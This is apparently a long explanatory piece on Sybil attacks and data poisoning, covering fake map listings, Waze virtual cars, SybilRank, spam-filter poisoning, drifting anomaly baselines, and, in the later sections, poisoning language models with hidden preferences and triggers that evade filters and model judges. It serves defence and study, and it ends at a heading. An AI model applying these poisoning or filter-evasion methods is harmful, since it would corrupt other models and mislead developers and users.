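New abusive listings peaked in June 2015, when fraudsters created 13.1% of the study's total, about twice the monthly average. The numbers fell from July, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a new defence. Google's tighter checks included a limit on how often it sent postcards to the same address and stricter rules on moving a business without verifying it again. Google also began to look more closely at businesses that changed category, since fraudsters had sometimes registered under a less suspicious category and later switched to locksmith.

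The abusive listings that got through lasted a median of 8.6 days, about 400 times as long as an unconfirmed road report. They received only 0.5% of all listing views on Google Maps, but abuse was much more common in some trades and places. On a typical day, 42.7% of American locksmith listings were abusive, and they attracted 11.1% of the views in that category, so Google's ranking kept many of them out of sight. In West Harrison, a small community north of New York City, 83.3% of the search results for locksmiths were abusive, compared with 15.6% in the city itself.

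These numbers leave out abuse that Google never detected, which Huang and colleagues had no way to count. Street photographs may be out of date and don't show what is inside a building, and the only sure way to expose a fake locksmith may be to hire one. Google therefore probably stopped less than 84.7% of abusive registrations. Some of the fall after June 2015 could also have happened because fraudsters learned to hide better.

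The median of 8.6 days would not include a case like that of Greg Psitos, a florist in Queens, New York. Nakashima (2018) reported for the Associated Press, in *Why you can't always trust your handy map app*, that someone had controlled Psitos's listing for four years without his knowledge. He found out when they marked the shop as closed on Valentine's Day, and it took him months to get the listing back.

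### Google's recent figures

Google now deals with far larger numbers. *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* gives its totals for 2024, and *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) gives those for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews blocked or removed | over 240 million | over 292 million |
| Edits to places stopped | over 70 million | 79 million |
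| Fake business profiles stopped or removed | over 12 million | over 13 million |
| Accounts restricted from posting | over 900,000 | over 782,000 |

Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* says the company blocked or removed 55 million reviews and nearly 3 million fake profiles in 2020. That was 20 million fewer reviews than the year before, which Google attributed to people going out less and writing fewer reviews overall. The increase since 2020 could be due to more fraud, better detection or more people using Google Maps.

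Google published more than a billion reviews in 2025, so it rejected a little over a fifth of the total. These figures measure how much Google catches, not how many fakes remain on the map or how long they last. Huang and colleagues' study is old but more informative on both points.

In April 2026 Google announced new defences against spam reviews. If a business receives a spike of them, Google removes the fakes, pauses new reviews for that business and tells the owner. Anomaly detection should work at the level of the individual business, because a few dozen false reviews can ruin a small restaurant's rating but would not be noticeable among a billion reviews. An attacker could perhaps trigger the pause deliberately to block honest reviews, but that would do less harm than leaving the fakes up.

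Google also uses its Gemini models to screen changes to place names for content such as political commentary. In August 2018, someone renamed the Russell Senate Office Building in Washington after Senator John McCain, who had just died, and the edit got past both Google's software and its human reviewers.

Verified owners now get an email about important edits before they go live, so they can object. This probably would not have helped Psitos, because the email would have gone to the person who had taken over his listing.

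### Vandalism that outlived its correction

Even a prompt correction may not reach everyone who has copied the data. OpenStreetMap is a free map that volunteers edit. In early August 2018, Nakashima reports, an anonymous user made more than 80 antisemitic changes to place names in New York and elsewhere. Another volunteer reversed them within two hours, and according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation nobody else noticed.

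But the edits had already entered the systems of Mapbox, a company that builds maps from more than 130 sources and supplies them to other apps. Mapbox's AI tool correctly flagged and quarantined them, and they sat in a queue for 20 days while human reviewers worked through a backlog. A reviewer then approved one by mistake, and it replaced the correct name. On 30 August, Snapchat users found New York City labelled "Jewtropolis".

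The vandalism reached the public even though OpenStreetMap's volunteers and Mapbox's software had both caught it. Mapbox judged the edit in isolation, although OpenStreetMap had undone it almost three weeks earlier. Comparing the label with the live OpenStreetMap before publication would have shown that it no longer existed there. Waze and Google Maps handled this better in Wang and colleagues' tests, synchronising later changes to an event as well as the original report.

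## Proving that a contributor is real

Google mailed postcards to check whether businesses existed. Waze needed a similar check for phones, because its server had accepted 1,000 virtual cars from a single machine. Wang and colleagues found that a simple script could register 1,000 Waze accounts in a day.

### Checks on accounts and phones

Wang and colleagues examined the usual ways of checking that an account or phone is real and found a weakness in each. Attackers can create email addresses automatically or buy them in bulk. They can pay services to have people solve CAPTCHAs, and honest drivers would find the puzzles a nuisance on a phone. Every phone has an identifying number, the IMEI, but public databases list real IMEIs and programs can generate fake ones. An app could try to recognise a phone by tiny manufacturing flaws in its motion sensors, but this method quickly becomes less accurate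 with large numbers of phones, such as 100,000, and Waze had 50 million users. Waze could also have rejected phones that didn't connect from a mobile network. That would have blocked the team's own server, but an attacker can send the traffic through a mobile data plan.

Most of these checks fail because the app runs on a device that the attacker controls, so the attacker can forge whatever the device sends. A code sent by text message can also be bypassed, although it looks stronger because it arrives through the phone network. *Exploiting Social Navigation* had recommended that Waze verify phone numbers, and Waze began requiring this in May 2016. Wang and colleagues then passed the check using a service that provides temporary phone numbers, and their virtual device could communicate with Waze's server as before.

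The text-message check was one of several changes that Waze made after hearing from the team. Most of them dealt with a different flaw, which let virtual cars follow real drivers. Waze showed users who was nearby, and its data included the exact second each person had created their account, which served as a permanent identifier. *Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives a timeline.

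| Date | What Waze changed | What the team could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Stopped collecting locations in the background or from stationary users, and hid where trips began and ended | Track people while they were driving |
| April 2016 | Encoded the app's messages and turned off social features in old versions | Decode the messages within a day |
| May 2016 | Required text-message verification, removed usernames and scrambled account creation times | Pass the text-message check, though following one person over many trips became very difficult |

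These changes did more for drivers' privacy than for the accuracy of the map. The first change reduced the location data that phones sent to Waze by nearly a factor of ten, but a script that makes up locations can ignore the app's rules about when to send them.

### How phones could vouch for one another

Wang and colleagues concluded that checking phones one at a time was very hard, and proposed using evidence that phones had been near each other instead. A virtual car can report any location, but it has no radio with which to connect directly to a real phone nearby.

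When two Waze users appear to be close together, the server would send one phone a random string of characters to broadcast as a Wi-Fi network name. The other phone would scan for networks and send the name it found back to the server. The string changes each time and Wi-Fi has a short range, so a correct answer is evidence that the phones were near each other. In a test with two Android phones in separate cars, driving on a highway at about 65 mph in normal traffic, the second phone picked up the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

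Each successful exchange links the two accounts, and repeated meetings strengthen the link. Over time the links form a network, which the team calls a proximity graph. A few points in it must be trustworthy from the start. The team suggested using public Wi-Fi networks for these, such as those in hotels, whose locations Waze could look up. A phone that contacts Waze through one of them and reports a matching position gets a link to it.

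An attacker can link virtual cars to one another at will, but needs a real phone, called a gateway, to link them to honest users. The fakes therefore form a cluster with few connections to everyone else. To find this cluster, the team used SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues introduced in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* to detect fake accounts on social networks.

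SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among the trusted points. At every step, each node in the network passes on all its trust in equal shares to its neighbours:

new trust of v = sum, over v's neighbours u, of (old trust of u / number of u's links)

In the version for Waze, stronger links carry larger shares of a node's trust. After a given number of steps, the trust at a node is proportional to the chance that someone who started at a trusted point and followed links at random would be at that node. SybilRank stops after a small number of steps, which grows with the logarithm of the number of users, and divides each node's trust by its number of links. The accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

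A network of eight nodes can show the effect. A hotel's Wi-Fi and three honest drivers are all linked to one another. The attacker's real phone has met one of the drivers, and the attacker has linked it to three virtual cars, which are also linked to one another. The hotel starts with 100 units of trust, and the process runs for three steps.

| Node | Links | Trust | Trust per link |
|---|---|---|---|
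| Hotel Wi-Fi | 3 | 18.5 | 6.2 |
| Each driver who has not met the attacker | 3 | 22.2 | 7.4 |
| Driver who has met the attacker | 4 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| Attacker's phone | 4 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Each virtual car | 3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The lowest score of any honest node is more than four times that of the attacker's phone and nearly nine times that of a virtual car. The process has to stop early because trust would otherwise keep spreading across the one link to the attacker until every node had the same score, about 3.8.

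### Ten thousand simulated drivers

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic graph because they knew of no public record of people's movements that was large enough, and collecting one from Waze would have raised privacy problems. They generated meetings among 10,000 users from published models of how people encounter one another, in which a few people meet many others and most meet few. They added 1,000 virtual cars, picked 10 trusted nodes at random and ran each test 50 times.

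They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen virtual car ranks below a randomly chosen real user. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With one gateway phone, the AUC stayed above 0.983 even when the phone had 50,000 links to honest users. Detection stayed highly accurate with fewer than 100 gateways, and the attacker needed at least 500 to reduce it to chance.

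Some honest users would still be classified as fake. To estimate error rates, the team treated the bottom 10% of accounts as fake. That is 1,100 of the 11,000, and at least 100 of those would be real people even if the ranking were perfect. The team suggested giving suspicious accounts less weight in traffic estimates instead of banning them, and lifting the restriction once a new user had made some links, perhaps after a single trip.

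Smaller fleets were somewhat harder to detect. With one gateway, the AUC was 0.99 for 100 virtual cars, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. The team considered the detection effective, but an attacker on an empty road in Texas had needed only one virtual car.

The method's performance on real roads would depend on how closely the synthetic graph resembles them. Drivers mostly meet others from their own city, so the team recommended placing trusted nodes in every area. Remote areas might remain a problem, because someone who drives a quiet road may meet few other users, and giving that person's reports less weight would make the road easier to attack.

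Wang and colleagues told Waze about the proposal but reported no deployment in *Ghost Riders*, and Söderhäll and colleagues knew of none by 2025.

### SybilRank on a real social network

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, using its 11 million users and 1.4 billion friendships as of August 2011. They inspected samples of the lowest-ranked accounts. Nearly all of the bottom 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the bottom 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after user reports were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours with the ranking, or in 10,300 hours with user reports.

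Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the proportion of fakes fell abruptly to about half and then to about a tenth. Some fakes ranked among real users because they had befriended many of them. Tuenti did not allow the researchers to publish an estimate of how many fakes the method missed.

Later detectors tried to address this weakness. Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, which also predicts which real users are likely to fall for fakes. It was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. That comparison must cover a different set of accounts from the bottom 200,000, since a precision of 90% can't increase tenfold. *Friend or Faux* (2020) relies on people responding differently to friend requests from fakes. Its method detected new fake accounts on Facebook with an AUC above 0.9 after they had sent only a few requests.

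A proximity graph should suffer less from this problem. On a social network, a fake account with an attractive photo can win friends from anywhere, but a virtual car can't gain links that way because they come from a Wi-Fi exchange that runs in the background, with no user to persuade.

### What a meeting doesn't prove

Simon Weckert's 99 phones would have evaded much of this protection. They had working radios, so each could have exchanged strings with passing drivers and earned its own links to honest users. Weckert didn't need virtual cars, though if he had used the phones as gateways for 1,000 of them, he would probably have failed, since SybilRank did well in the simulation against fewer than 100 gateways. His false jam depended on the phones being taken for separate drivers, and the graph shows only that a phone exists and has been near other phones. Waze could perhaps have noticed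 that the 99 phones were always together, unlike those of bus passengers, who separate after the ride.

A real phone can also send false reports. Because links would last for months, an attacker could earn them by driving normally and then feed the phone false GPS positions.

The estimate of 500 gateways may also overstate the cost of an attack, because it assumes a separate phone for each gateway. Given how the exchange works, one phone in a moving car could pick up the broadcast names and pass them over the internet to hundreds of virtual cars claiming to be in the same place. Timing the replies would not help much to detect this, since a Wi-Fi scan takes a second or two and a message over the internet takes far less. Waze would have to look for many accounts that always met the same people at the same moment.

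### Thousands of accounts at an AI company

Chatbot users don't physically encounter one another as drivers do, so AI companies have to rely on account checks, payment and patterns of use. Some of the best evidence on how well these methods work comes from attempts to copy models rather than poison them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. They were training their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which many honest users would exceed. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. Whenever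 Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported an even larger operation, in which Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July, at a peak of nearly 3 million a day. One group of almost 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. After Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Resellers also used stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. A stolen card is particularly hard for a provenance check to catch because it belongs to a real, distinct person.

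These are Anthropic's own figures and attributions. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic did not report that any of the accounts tried to corrupt Claude's training. But if copiers can keep thousands of accounts at a company that is looking for them, a poisoner probably can too, and might attract less attention by sending far fewer messages.

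Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. In a proximity graph, links to other accounts are evidence that a user is real, but the links between these accounts suggested a single owner. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together.

### What a fake account costs

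Phone verification is cheap to defeat in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of passing one text-message check in the year to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | One check | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
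| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |

The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), tracks prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers from one large seller and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms now block many cheap virtual numbers, but they find it much harder to tell a seller's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

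The high prices in Japan and Australia reflect the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. These rules help only if the service checks which country a number comes from. Otherwise, an attacker can buy British numbers instead. Even at Japanese prices, a company or a government could afford 1,000 accounts.

### Identity documents, devices and signatures

An identity document costs more to fake or borrow than a phone number. Anthropic sometimes requires an identity document when it suspects abuse, and bans accounts that fail the check. Its *Identity verification on Claude* specifies a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and users may also have to take a live selfie. OpenAI has a limit that is more directly useful against Sybil attacks. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), each document can verify only one organisation for API access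 every 90 days, so an attacker who wanted to verify 1,000 organisations at once would need 1,000 documents.

But an account can pass to someone else after the check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a website that sells TikTok accounts in bulk and advertises some as already verified under a real name, which implies that they have passed China's national ID check. The advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts work. Google's postcards had the same weakness, because their PINs worked for anyone who had them.

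In device attestation, a secure chip in the phone signs a statement that the device is genuine and is running an unmodified app. This should be much stronger than a secret stored in the app. Yik Yak, an anonymous messaging app, used such a secret to authenticate its messages, but Wang and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could extract it. Attestation would make it much harder to run 1,000 virtual cars on one server, but it would have accepted all of Weckert's phones. It is also a poor fit for AI services that companies pay to use in their own software, because many legitimate requests to those services come from servers.

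Proof of personhood tries to give each person exactly one credential, for instance by scanning their irises, and can keep their name from the services they use. The organisation that issues the credentials acts as the central authority that Douceur considered necessary. It can stop someone from enrolling 1,000 times, but not from paying 1,000 people to lend their credentials.

Signed interaction logs protect the record of a conversation but don't identify the person. A company that signs each answer when the model produces it can later reject ratings of conversations that never took place. But a fake user who has a real conversation and then rates it dishonestly would still produce a valid log.

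### What users give up

Most of these checks collect information the system doesn't otherwise need. A proximity graph records who has been near whom, and how often, which is sensitive in an app that had already let strangers track its users. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk by making the broadcast names random, so that a bystander couldn't use them to recognise a phone, and by having phones perform the exchange only occasionally. Waze already receives drivers' positions, so it could work out many of their meetings without the graph. But a permanent list of meetings could still leak after Waze had deleted the positions.

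The objection is stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things they would not want linked to their passport. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, reported on such concerns when Anthropic announced a policy, effective 8 July, that covers ID scans, selfies and templates of facial geometry. Users had already criticised Persona, which does the checking, over how long it keeps data, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

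Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the policy affected only a small number of people whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page describes broader use, including prompts when people access certain features and during routine checks. The company also promises there that it uses the data only to confirm who someone is.

Identity checks can also shut out honest users. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (October 2026) reported that people with Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost their accounts after verification. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

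A company can limit the intrusion by leaving the checking to a separate party. Huxiu reports that when OpenAI needs to confirm that a user is an adult, it learns only the result of the check. With a similar arrangement, a company could learn that two raters are different people without learning who they are.

Another option is to let people remain anonymous but give their feedback less weight, as *Exploiting Social Navigation* suggested for Waze drivers who didn't verify a phone number. People who value their privacy would then have less say in how the system behaves. Lower weights also offer little protection where the attacker supplies a large share of the local feedback. If an unverified vote counts for a tenth of a verified one, 1,000 fake users still have the influence of 100 verified people and can easily outweigh ten verified ratings.

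## Spam filters and the detection of abnormal training data

A company that can't identify its contributors can still examine what they contribute. Makers of spam filters have had to do this for more than 20 years. Spammers keep changing their wording, so filters need regular retraining, and spammers write much of the mail available for that retraining.

By 2006 the industry was arguing about whether this left filters open to poisoning. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) examined a claim by the email security company Postini that spammers could do lasting harm by hiding ordinary words in spam. Users who corrected the filter for letting such a message through would teach it to treat those words as signs of spam.

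### How a word-based filter learns

SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads by 2008, gives each word a score based on past mail:

score of w = share of spam containing w / (share of spam containing w + share of good mail containing w)

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0, for a word found only in good mail, to 1, for a word found only in spam. If few past messages contain the word, SpamBayes pulls its score towards a neutral value. To judge a new message, it takes the most extreme word scores, up to 150 of them, and combines them into one number between 0 and 1, treating each word as independent evidence. By default, it marks the message as good if that number is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" if it is in between.

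Suppose an organisation trains the filter on 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker then sends 100 more spam messages, each containing the same two words, one rare and one common. Without the small adjustment for rare words, the scores change as follows.

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Good messages containing it | 40 | 1,000 |
| Spam messages containing it before the attack | 2 | 50 |
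| Score before the attack | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score after the attack | 0.71 | 0.13 |

The attacker sent 1% of all the mail but 100 of the 102 spam messages that contain the rare word, so the local share for that word is very high. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out that the next message will probably contain several rare words, even though any given one is unlikely to appear. An attacker who poisons thousands of rare words can therefore affect almost any message.

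### What 1% of the training mail can do

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested such attacks on the SpamBayes filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The attacks aimed to make the filter block good mail. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrained the filter on everyone's mail, perhaps once a week. The attacker could write the text of messages but not their headers, and the filter always correctly learned these messages as spam.

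The first attack was indiscriminate. Each message contained 90,000 words that were common on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. Most people would switch off such a filter and then see the spammer's advertisements.

The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail combined. Limiting how much any one message could influence the filter would have helped, although Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to checks on message size.

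The second attack was targeted. For example, a contractor might try to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending spam that contains the names of the rival's company, products and staff. The team added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000. If the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the future message, the filter changed its classification of that message 60% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the message out of the inbox 90% of the time. These figures come from only 20 target messages. The attack needed far fewer words than the first one and had little effect on other mail.

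### Rejecting mail that makes the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which judges a message by the harm it does to the filter rather than by what it looks like. The defence trains one small filter without the new message and another with it, then tests both on mail whose correct labels are already known. If the second filter performs noticeably worse, the defence keeps the message out of the training data.

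In the first test, each small filter learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the team averaged the results over five random samples. Every message from the indiscriminate attack reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught all the attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

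The defence did not catch the targeted attack. A message designed to block one future bid barely worsens the filter's performance on other mail, and the bid isn't in the test set because it hasn't arrived. In a larger test, the defence removed only 7% of targeted attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words. It removed 25% when the attacker knew every word, but the filter still misclassified most of the targeted mail.

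In the larger test, the defence also rejected about 3% of ordinary messages when there was no attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that the share of good mail the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam it classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%. Some ordinary messages evidently harm a filter's performance more than they help it. Training also took about 100 times as long, though the team had not tried to make it efficient.

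The indiscriminate attack raised the scores of good mail and spam alike, so another defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training. Good mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter marked nearly all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled 1% of the mail.

### False reports to Gmail

SpamBayes was meant for individuals and small organisations, whose members have little reason to mislabel their own mail. A free webmail service is different because many of its users may be malicious. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker supply only messages labelled as spam. They expected that messages labelled as good would allow stronger attacks that put spam in people's inboxes. Anyone with a Gmail account can label a message as good by reporting it as "not spam".

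*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes advanced spammer groups trying to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much extra spam got through. The attempts show that spammers thought the attack was worth their time, which is weaker evidence that it worked. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so false reports would not have affected every part of the filter directly.

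Bursztein recommends three precautions. The first is to limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts each report 200 messages, while 50,000 honest users report two each. The fake accounts supply two thirds of the reports. If the company counts at most five reports per account, their share falls to under 5%. But 20,000 fake accounts could still supply half the reports under that limit, so its effectiveness depends on how well the company checks who can open an account.

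The second precaution is to run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and see how much has changed. The third is to keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages, and release the new filter only if it classifies them correctly. This test should catch broad damage, but like the Berkeley defence, it can't reveal harm to a kind of message that isn't in the set.

Users can also file false reports against things they dislike. In 2017, members of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to bring down the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein advises companies to check that feedback is authentic before letting it trigger a penalty.

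### A baseline that moves

Comparing each version with the previous one works best against sudden changes, because a patient attacker can make every change small enough to pass. Anomaly detectors have the same problem if they learn what is normal from recent data, as Waze apparently did when the Technion bots raised its estimate of a road's usual speed before faking a jam.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied this in a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector monitored a backbone network, which carries traffic between other networks. It learned the few patterns that explained most of the normal variation in traffic and raised an alarm when new measurements fitted them badly. Before the denial-of-service attack, the attacker sent bursts of junk traffic along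 one route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 4% of attacks before poisoning. After a week in which junk increased traffic on the route by an average of 10%, it missed 24% (28% according to the 2011 paper). When the attacker increased traffic more slowly, by 5% from one week to the next, an attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. The operator in these tests removed flagged data before retraining, but any poison that one week's detector missed stayed in the training data for the next and made that detector more tolerant.

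In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how quickly an attacker can shift the average in a simpler detector, which flags any reading too far from that average. Suppose a company tracks hourly ratings from one region. The average is 100, and the detector flags any count more than 20 away from it. After each count it accepts, the detector moves the average a thousandth of the way toward that count.

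If the attacker controls every reading, the best strategy is always to report exactly 20 above the current baseline. None of these readings sets off an alarm, and each one raises the baseline by 0.02. After 4,000 of them the baseline is 180, and the detector accepts a reading of 200, which it would have flagged at the start. The attack is much slower if the detector averages all its past readings, starting with 1,000 genuine ones.

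| Reading the attacker wants accepted | Baseline needed | False readings needed if old data fades | False readings needed if the detector never forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 120 | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 160 | 140 | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 200 | 180 | 4,000 | about 54,000 |

In general, to move the baseline by D times the alarm distance, the attacker needs nD false readings if the detector discards old readings, and at least n(e^D − 1) if it keeps every reading, where n is 1,000 here. But a detector that keeps every reading also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, such as a product becoming popular in a new country.

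An attacker who supplies only part of the data can't move the baseline indefinitely, because genuine readings keep pulling it back. If the attacker supplies a share v of the readings, the average shift levels off at v/(1 − v) times the alarm distance. The baseline therefore settles at about 102 when the attacker supplies 10% of the readings, at 120 with half, and at 180 with 80%.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest reading. In practice, the detector would start to reject the lower honest readings as the baseline rose, which would increase the attacker's share of the readings it accepted. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered a detector that stops learning when it raises too many false alarms, and found that this greatly limits the attack. A rise in the number of honest users flagged as abnormal can be a sign that someone has moved the baseline.

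In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a more robust method for the network detector. It measures variation in traffic using the typical distance from the median, which a few huge bursts barely affect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports that this substantially reduced the influence of outliers and let the detector reject poisoned data.

According to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) showed that, on simple classification tasks, poisoned data could get past filters meant to remove suspicious data before training. Any such filter must draw a line between normal and abnormal data. An attacker who knows roughly where that line is can look for the most damaging data the filter will still allow, just as the false ratings above always stayed exactly 20 from the baseline.

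### Poison hidden in ordinary answers

These older results all concern systems that use word counts, traffic volumes or other fairly simple data. Language models learn from whole texts, which gives an attacker many more ways to hide a signal.

Draganov and colleagues instructed a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, using about 100 text patterns and a second model that checked each answer three times. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

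Other models trained on these answers still acquired the preference. The team removed a random 10% of the Reagan answers and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest. It then named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of test questions, while models trained on clean answers almost never did.

The team tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model as a judge, which was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time after the judge had filtered the data. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the figure only to 60%. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the attack for one of the four targets.

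The same kinds of filter did much better against other attacks. One filter compared word frequencies in the suspect data with those in a reference set, and the other was the language-model judge.

| Poisoned data | Caught by word frequencies | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an odd trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to act like Hitler | 100% | 100% |
| A dataset about Israeli dishes that plants a hidden behaviour | 0% | 100% |
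| Two kinds of coded answers | not reported | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The filters worked without special knowledge of the attack only in the first row. In the other rows, the judge had a description of the attack, and the word filter had a closely matched clean dataset for comparison. For the coded answers, the judge also had the codebook. The results therefore show that language models can find subtle poison if someone tells them what to look for, but a company facing a new attack usually can't tell them that.

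In the main tests of Phantom Transfer, all of the training data was poisoned, and further tests showed that the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. A few hundred fake users would therefore probably have little effect on a system that learns from millions. A company that got most of its examples from a single supplier would be much more exposed, and could reduce the risk by limiting how much it takes from any one source. The attack was tested only on models trained on written answers, not on models that learn from rewards.

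### Comments that survive data cleaning

Quality filters might remove poison by accident, since developers discard most of the web text they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* for comments that anyone can post on public web pages. They inserted false comments into saved copies of real pages, to avoid affecting live sites, and then ran the pages through the steps developers use to prepare training data.

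About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Filters for things like length and repetition, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Earlier research had found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in a model regardless of its size. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

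The filters were strict but barely distinguished poisoned comments from natural ones. They passed 7.2% of pages with natural comments and 5.5% of pages with poisoned ones. If half of the comments were poisoned before filtering, about 43% of those that remained would be poisoned.

Other steps helped more. Text extraction removed all advertisements, so an attacker couldn't use them to poison this kind of data. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed crude poison, such as repeated instructions and strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived.

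Graf and colleagues also trained models of different sizes on poisoned text that favoured one of two companies, such as Airbus and Boeing. The models took on the bias, but later training on clean conversations weakened it, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept around 40% of the bias, while one about ten times larger kept under 15%. All the models were far smaller than commercial chatbots.

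### Testing the finished model

If filters miss the poison, a developer can still look for damage in the trained model, as the Berkeley defence did with spam filters. General tests of ability are poorly suited to finding it. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 honest ones to make models mention a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever they did one task, such as writing a poem from a title. In their most vulnerable set-ups, 11 of the 12 models mentioned the chosen item more than 70% of the time. The average over all models and set-ups was 38.8%.

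The poisoned models' scores on three standard tests differed from those of the original models by an average of one percentage point, and the planted words rarely appeared in other tasks. The attacker supplied only 1% of the training data but all of the examples for the poetry task. A few honest poems might have made the attack harder. Sun and colleagues also found that a simple change to training, having the model learn to predict the instructions as well as the answers, substantially weakened the attack.

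More direct questions can help detect poisoning. When Draganov and colleagues put questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" to a model with the pro-Reagan poison, a second model flagged it as suspicious every time, but also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

### Honest data that looks abnormal

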